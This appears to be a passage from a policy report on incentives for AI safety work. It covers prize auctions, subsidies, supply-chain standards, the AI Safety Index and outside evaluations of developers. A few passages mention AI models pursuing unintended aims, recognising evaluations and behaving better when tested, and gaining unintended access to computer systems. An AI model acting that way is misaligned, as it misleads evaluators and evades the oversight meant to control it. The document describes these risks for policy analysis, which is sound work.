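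Under the higher standard everyone spends £38.3 million, whereas spending in the auction ranges from £30 million to £55 million. The standard therefore suits security against theft, while the auction suits the search for a breakthrough.

A higher standard would exclude developers who value deployment at less than £38.3 million. Whether that is a loss depends on how useful and how dangerous their models are. The regulator may also not know what level of safety is feasible. If it sets the standard too high, it could close the market. A premium instead lets developers show that they can do more at a reasonable cost.

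The auction is more vulnerable to collusion than a fixed standard. If every developer stopped at the threshold and the regulator broke ties at random, each would have a 50% chance of winning the premium and spend nothing extra. A developer that values the premium at £40 million would gain £20 million on average, compared with £16 million without collusion. All developers would be better off except those with the very highest value, who would be no worse off. Any developer could break the agreement by spending slightly more, but the regulator would repeat the auction, so the others could retaliate. Under a fixed standard, developers would gain nothing from such an agreement once the regulator had set the level.

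### Paying for the score itself

The regulator could instead pay each developer according to its own score. A developer would then improve its model until another point cost more to gain than the regulator paid for it, whatever its rivals did. It would have no reason to give up when a rival was far ahead, and developers would gain nothing by holding back together. But the regulator couldn't know the total cost in advance, because it would have to pay every developer that did well.

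*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind in which a developer pays to enter and receives a licence whose value depends on test results. The regulator sets the terms so that entering is worthwhile on average only for developers whose models comply.

Suppose a model complies if it gives a dangerous answer less than 1 percent of the time. Entry costs a developer £1 million, and it receives a licence worth £2.5 million if its model answers 100 test questions without a dangerous answer. A model with a 0.5 percent failure rate has a 61 percent chance of passing, so the expected value of the licence is £1.5 million. At a failure rate of 2 percent, the chance is 13 percent and the expected value is only £0.3 million, so the developer does better to stay out, even though the regulator doesn't know the model's failure rate.

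The contest works only if developers know roughly how safe their models are. It deters non-compliance but doesn't physically prevent deployment, so regulators would still need to watch any developer that expected large profits from an unlicensed model.

### When ranks are better

Ranks are useful when the same event affects everyone's score. Suppose three models score 90, 85 and 80 on a safety test, and the standard is 80. Then someone finds a new way to trick models into dangerous answers, and each score falls by 15 points. All three now fail the standard, but their order hasn't changed, so paying by rank still rewards the developer that did the most safety work.

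More precisely, suppose each score equals effort plus a shock common to all developers and some luck of the developer's own. Let σ²_C be the variance of the common shock and σ²_L the variance of individual luck. Then:

- The noise in one developer's score has variance σ²_C + σ²_L.
- The noise in the difference between two developers' scores has variance 2σ²_L.

Comparing two developers cancels the common shock but adds the rival's luck, so it is less noisy than a fixed standard only if the common shock varies more than individual luck. If the standard deviation is 15 points for the shock and 5 for luck, comparison reduces the noise from about 16 points to 7. If those figures were reversed, comparison would increase the noise from about 16 points to 21, and the regulator would do better to judge each developer against a fixed standard.

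Ranks also help when the regulator can tell which of two models is safer but can't say by how much. Bornstein and colleagues note that their auction needs only an ordering, so the regulator could divide passing models into high, medium and low. But the threshold still requires an absolute judgement. In the example of the new trick, a regulator that kept its threshold at 80 would have to block all three models and could award no premiums.

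A fixed standard can become outdated as models improve, while a contest keeps rewarding whoever is ahead. Bornstein and colleagues extend their auction to repeated rounds, in which developers can resubmit models and win the premium again. Developers might then submit unfinished models early for a chance at an extra premium, so they suggest limiting the number of submissions or auctions.

### Subsidies for computing power and for safety work

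A subsidy lowers the cost of effort instead of rewarding the result. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies subsidies for computing power, which developers can use for either safety or performance. In its model, a developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, as in the simplest Tullock contest.

If a developer uses *Xₛ* of its computing power for safety and *Xₚ* for performance, the results are:

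performance = B × Xₚ^β

safety = A × Xₛ^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, and θ measures how much harder those odds are to maintain as performance improves. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the developer uses four times as much computing power for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, safety rises by 41 percent. If θ is 1.5, it falls by 29 percent, because the more powerful system is harder to control.

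Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power makes a race between identical developers more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is less. A modest subsidy for only one developer can also reduce safety. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the favoured developer wants only to win. If it also valued performance for its own sake, it might keep improving performance.

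Subsidising the most careful developer can backfire. If that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the subsidy may push the rival into cutting corners, and the subsidised developer's extra caution may not make up for it. Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, which doesn't prove that they hold in general.

Subsidising only safety work should be less risky. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that such a subsidy raises total safety investment if it goes to the companies whose spending determines the final level of safety. His model covers everyday failures such as toxic answers and bad advice, but not catastrophic risk.

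A grant for safety may still pay for work that a developer would have done anyway. A developer that plans to spend £20 million on safety and receives a £10 million grant can cut its own safety spending to £10 million and use the £10 million this frees for capability research. A subsidy that covers part of the cost of each additional safety project would be harder to divert, but the regulator would have to know what the developer had planned in order to tell which projects were additional.

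### Standards that cover only part of the supply chain

Many companies build products on other developers' models, so a regulator has to decide whether its standard applies to the general-purpose model, the finished product or both.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety standard that applies only to finished products can make them less safe. In the paper's simplest model, a general-purpose developer raises safety from 0 to some level, and a specialist then raises it further. Each pays the square of the amount it adds. The product earns revenue equal to its final safety level, and the table is based on an equal split of that revenue between the two companies.

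| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the general model, 1 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so the developer has a reason to contribute. Once the law requires 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing and leave all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist accepts because it still makes a tiny profit. Final safety falls slightly, and the developer benefits at the specialist's expense.

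Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their simplest model, some weak standard has this effect however the companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes it all. A standard at or above the unregulated level of safety can't backfire. Standards for both companies can raise both companies' profits, as in the last row, because each would like the other to contribute more and the law requires it to.

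Tsoy finds no such backfiring. In his model, specialists work towards a fixed total level of safety, so they do more if the general-purpose developer does less, and a standard below that total changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a specialist adds a fixed amount, so the final level falls if the developer does less. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether a specialist can fully replace safety work that the developer left out. That seems plausible for stopping a travel company's chatbot from giving legal advice, but much less so for preventing a general-purpose model from deceiving its users.

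The same problem affects whom a regulator should rank. If ten specialists use the same general-purpose model, an improvement to that model raises all their scores by about the same amount and leaves their ranks unchanged. The specialists would pay the original developer for the improvement if the regulator rewarded absolute scores, but not to win a premium based on rank. A contest between specialists would therefore do little to encourage safety work on their shared model, so the regulator would need to rank the general-purpose developers or set them a standard.

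## Can developers be ranked on safety effort without distorting it?

Ranking developers on safety effort would probably distort it somewhat. Outsiders can sort developers into rough groups, but they mostly see documents and test results, not effort. A large prize would encourage developers to improve whatever the judges can see.

### What an outsider can observe

Suppose a developer spends £20 million on what it calls its safety team. If half of the team's work makes the model better at following instructions, which customers would have paid for anyway, the developer's safety effort is smaller than its spending. If the rest goes into a method that fails, the developer has still made an effort, but the model is no safer. And if the team trains the model on questions like those in a public safety test, the model's score may rise more than its safety.

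| Quantity | Meaning | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Money and computing power that the developer labels as safety | Whatever the company discloses |
| Effort | Resources that really go into reducing harm | Little, without access to staff and internal records |
| Test results | How a model behaves on particular tests | A lot for public models, much less for internal ones |
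| Actual safety | How likely the model is to cause harm, and how much | Common failures over time, but rare disasters only once they happen |

Actual safety matters most and is the hardest to observe. Suppose one developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 1 in 100 chance. The second developer is ten times as dangerous, but there is a 95 percent chance that neither causes a catastrophe within five years.

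### The AI Safety Index

The nearest thing to an existing safety contest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks, which are a company's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities
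- existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The seven reviewers include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, a co-author of the model of computing subsidies described earlier. Each reviewer graded some or all of the domains from F (0) to A+ (4.3), using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

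The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December.

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Place | Score, July 2026 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 6 | 1.32 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 5 | 0.88 | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 8 | 0.87 | 6 |
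| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 0.65 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 7 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | 9 |

Only Meta's score improved. Alibaba rose two places even though its score fell, because xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell further. A prize based on rank would have rewarded Alibaba for the rise.

In the Future of Life Institute's December edition, the companies in fourth to eighth place were only 0.19 apart, and one full letter grade in a single domain is worth about 0.17. Small changes in score may not reflect changes in the companies, because the July 2025 edition added two indicators and a new reviewer. The top of the table is more stable, with the same three companies leading in the same order in both editions.

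Disclosure may partly explain why Meta and xAI swapped places. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was the only American company that had not answered the December survey. Meta answered for the July edition, but xAI didn't. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers also give reviewers evidence for the other domains.

The Index offers no prize money. The Future of Life Institute, which runs it, describes the aim in its summary as creating "reputational pressure" to counter the commercial rewards for neglecting safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He had earlier cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. These are plausible signs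 of influence, but they come from the head of the institute, and Google may have had other reasons for the change.

### Why the weakened pledges don't settle whether rankings work

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic, for example, went from committing to a pause to saying it would consider one, depending on its competitors.

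Nobody knows what the four companies would have done without the Index, so this doesn't prove that reputation can't restrain a company in a race. They might have dropped their pledges sooner, or done the same. Models also became much more capable over this period, which probably gave companies more to lose by pausing. A ranking without prize money may have been too weak to offset that, in which case a larger reward could still work. With nine companies and a few editions, it would be hard to separate the Index's effect from everything else that changed.

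The retreat does show a problem with paying by rank, which is that the leaders can all lower their standards together without changing their order. The top three kept their places, their scores fell by at most 0.07, and Meta moved up. All four would have failed a fixed standard that required a promise to pause.

### Measured work can crowd out other work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding measured work can reduce unmeasured work. If two tasks need the same people, doing more of one makes the other harder to do.

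Suppose a developer puts effort *x* into passing safety tests and effort *y* into protecting its models from thieves. The total cost is:

x²/2 + y²/2 + xy/2

The last term is there because both tasks need the same engineers. Even without a prize, each unit of either effort is worth 1 to the developer, because it wants to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. A regulator that can measure only test results then adds a reward of *w* for each unit of *x*. The developer increases each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

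x + y/2 = 1 + w

y + x/2 = 1

| Reward *w* | Effort on tests | Effort on security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The reward raises total effort by half, but whether this helps the public depends on which safety work is needed. If the main danger is theft, the developer has stopped doing the work that protects against it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives, or none, can be best when an important part of a job is hard to measure.

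In a contest, *w* is the extra prize money a developer can expect from a slightly better score. A single first prize gives most of that incentive to the strongest developers, so it would distort their work the most. Dividing the budget into several prizes would distort the strongest developers' work less and the other developers' work more.

Some of the best evidence comes from schools. Brian Jacob found in 2005 that maths and reading scores in Chicago rose sharply after the city attached serious consequences to its tests. But younger pupils did no better on a state exam that carried no such consequences, and teachers shifted time away from science and social studies.

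Nobody has shown that the AI Safety Index has had this effect, but it has the same kind of gap. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Its web page also advises companies on how to raise their scores with "relatively modest effort", such as by publishing a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. Both are useful, but a company can publish a good policy and still punish people who speak out. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which they could do only because the agreement had become public.

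### Ranks discourage developers from helping rivals

Edward Lazear pointed out in 1989 that a worker competing on rank can gain as much from a rival performing worse as from performing better themselves. The temptation to sabotage a colleague, or not to help them, grows with the gap between the prizes. Lazear saw this as a reason for firms to pay people more equally.

An AI developer could get ahead without sabotaging anyone, by keeping a safety finding to itself. Suppose three developers have equally safe models and compete for £90 million. One discovers a fix that would work for all of them. If it keeps the fix private, it is certain to come first. If it publishes the fix, all three tie again and each can expect £30 million.

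| Division of £90 million | Winnings if the fix stays private | Expected winnings if published | Cost of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| £90m, £0, £0 | £90m | £30m | £60m |
| £67.5m, £22.5m, £0 | £67.5m | £30m | £37.5m |
| £45m, £45m, £0 | £45m | £30m | £15m |

In general, a developer that publishes a discovery loses the first prize minus an equal share of the budget. A second prize reduces this loss, which gives the designer another reason to consider one. In the earlier three-contestant example with linear costs, splitting the budget equally between two prizes reduced total effort by 15 percent, but it also reduces the loss from publishing by 75 percent. If safety depends mostly on findings that every developer can use, the second prize could easily be worth the lost effort.

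Ordinary workplaces provide some support for Lazear's argument. In a 1998 study of Australian workers, Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey found that people helped their colleagues less where the incentives to win promotion were stronger.

AI developers share some safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a pilot in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Felstead argues that fear of competition law may already discourage closer cooperation, even where that fear has little legal basis. A rank-based prize would add a financial reason to share less. There is no direct evidence that any developer has withheld a safety finding to protect its place in the Index, but this is unsurprising because a place earns no money.

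### Safety scores can rise because capability does

Richard Ren and colleagues called this problem "safetywashing" in 2024. They combined the results of standard capability tests into one score for each of dozens of models, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety tests. Many of the safety scores rose with capability. For example, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions is easier for a model that knows more.

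A prize based on such a test would partly be an additional prize for capability. A developer could win it by training a larger model, which it already wanted to do, and the prize would speed up the race that makes safety work more urgent. Other tests have the opposite problem. More capable models usually know more about dangerous biology, so a ranking that penalised this knowledge would favour weak models, even if their developers had taken no precautions.

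One remedy is to compare each model with what its capability would predict. Suppose that, across many models, the average safety score is 30 plus 0.6 times the capability score:

| Developer | Capability | Predicted safety score | Actual safety score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 | 88 | +4 |
| B | 60 | 66 | 75 | +9 |

A has the higher safety score, but B scored higher than its capability would predict. The difference between actual and predicted scores is probably a better measure of effort, and the actual score a better measure of how the model behaves. A regulator would have to choose which to reward. If it rewarded the difference, a developer could also improve its rank by doing badly on the capability test, unless customers relied on the same test.

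The Index is less exposed to this problem than a ranking based on tests alone, because only four of its 37 indicators are sets of safety benchmarks. Alibaba did better on these than reviewers expected but still got an F for risk assessment. In the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute reports a related criticism from its reviewers, who say companies may market their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

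### How hard it is to judge even one developer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published some of the most detailed outside reviews of a developer's safety claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

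Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough to prevent one. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public report made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

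Each of these findings is a problem for a ranking. If low capability can make a model safe, a developer that makes no safety effort could rank above a careful one with a stronger model. And if private evidence changes the assessment of one company, a panel that sees only public evidence could rank several companies in the wrong order.

More access helps reviewers, but they still have to use judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data to assess a different danger, that of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, and also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

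To rank six developers, an evaluator would need similar access to all of them. If it ordered each of the five neighbouring pairs in the ranking correctly 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get the whole order right only about a third of the time.

But the regulator may not need the whole order. It only has to identify the best developer if there is a single first prize, or the worst if everyone but the last gets an equal prize. In the 2026 Index, the widest gap between neighbours is 0.69, separating Google DeepMind in third place from Meta in fourth, so the panel could probably identify the top three more reliably than it could order the companies below. However, a prize boundary in a wide gap gives developers little reason to work harder, because nobody is close to crossing it. As in Drugov and Ryvkin's model of luck, incentives are strongest where contestants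 are close together, which is also where a judge is most likely to make a mistake.

### Minimum controls instead of ranks

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 mentioned earlier, avoids comparing companies. Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

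1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it gains access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external teams.

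The accord set no dates for any of this. In December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards for the controls, and try to convene the board committee to check that the company is complying |

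There is no date by which the auditors must finish. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

Checking whether one company's controls work is easier than judging which of six companies has the best ones. Every company can pass an audit, so none loses a place by helping another improve its controls. But a company gains nothing under the accord by doing more than the minimum, and rewarding that extra effort was the main argument for a contest. Multitasking also remains a problem, because a company could concentrate on the controls that its auditor will check. Each company hires its own auditor, and the Future of Life Institute already sees payments from developers as a constraint on the independence of outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

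### Ways to reduce the distortions

Expert panels are harder to game than a formula. The Index's reviewers decide how much weight each indicator deserves, so a company can't calculate exactly how much a new policy will raise its grade. Reviewers can also mark down a company whose conduct contradicts its documents. But the choice of experts affects the result. Axios notes that several panel members share strong concerns about advanced AI, and Mistral told the outlet that the Index penalises companies like itself that let anyone download and modify their models. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, which protects reviewers from pressure, but a company that lost a large prize would probably demand an explanation.

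Hidden tests make it harder to prepare for particular questions, and a regulator can also hide which area it will test. In the earlier example with a reward of 1, the developer put all its effort into safety tests and none into security. Suppose the regulator still measures and rewards only one area, but chooses it by coin toss after the developer has done its work. Each unit of effort in either area now earns an expected reward of one half, so the developer puts 1 unit into each, for the same total of 2.

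This works only if the regulator can measure security when the coin toss calls for it. Reusing a test can also leak its questions. Even if the questions stay secret, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

Embedded evaluators could observe effort more directly. Someone who works alongside a developer's staff can see whether the safety team does safety work, and whether managers listen when it asks for a delay. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and in October the company said it had given this to six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

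Before the October terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The new terms give METR more freedom to publish, but Anthropic still grants the access. A regulator that wanted to award prizes would need a legal right to place evaluators in every competing company, and would have to make sure they all applied the same standard. A common evaluator is at least feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

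The most direct way to discourage developers from withholding findings is to make prizes depend on publication. In the example with three developers, the regulator could award the £90 million for the most useful published fix instead of the safest model, so a developer would have to share its fix to win. Judges would still have to decide which fix was most useful, and developers might keep unfinished work secret until they could claim the credit. They might also publish too little detail for others to use the result, so the regulator could hold back part of the prize until a rival had reproduced it.

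Some findings, such as a new way to trick models into giving dangerous answers, would help attackers if published. The regulator could count sharing these confidentially with the other developers as publication. Felstead proposes legislation and official guidance to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation competition law allows, and developers would probably want that assurance before competing for a prize that required them to share.
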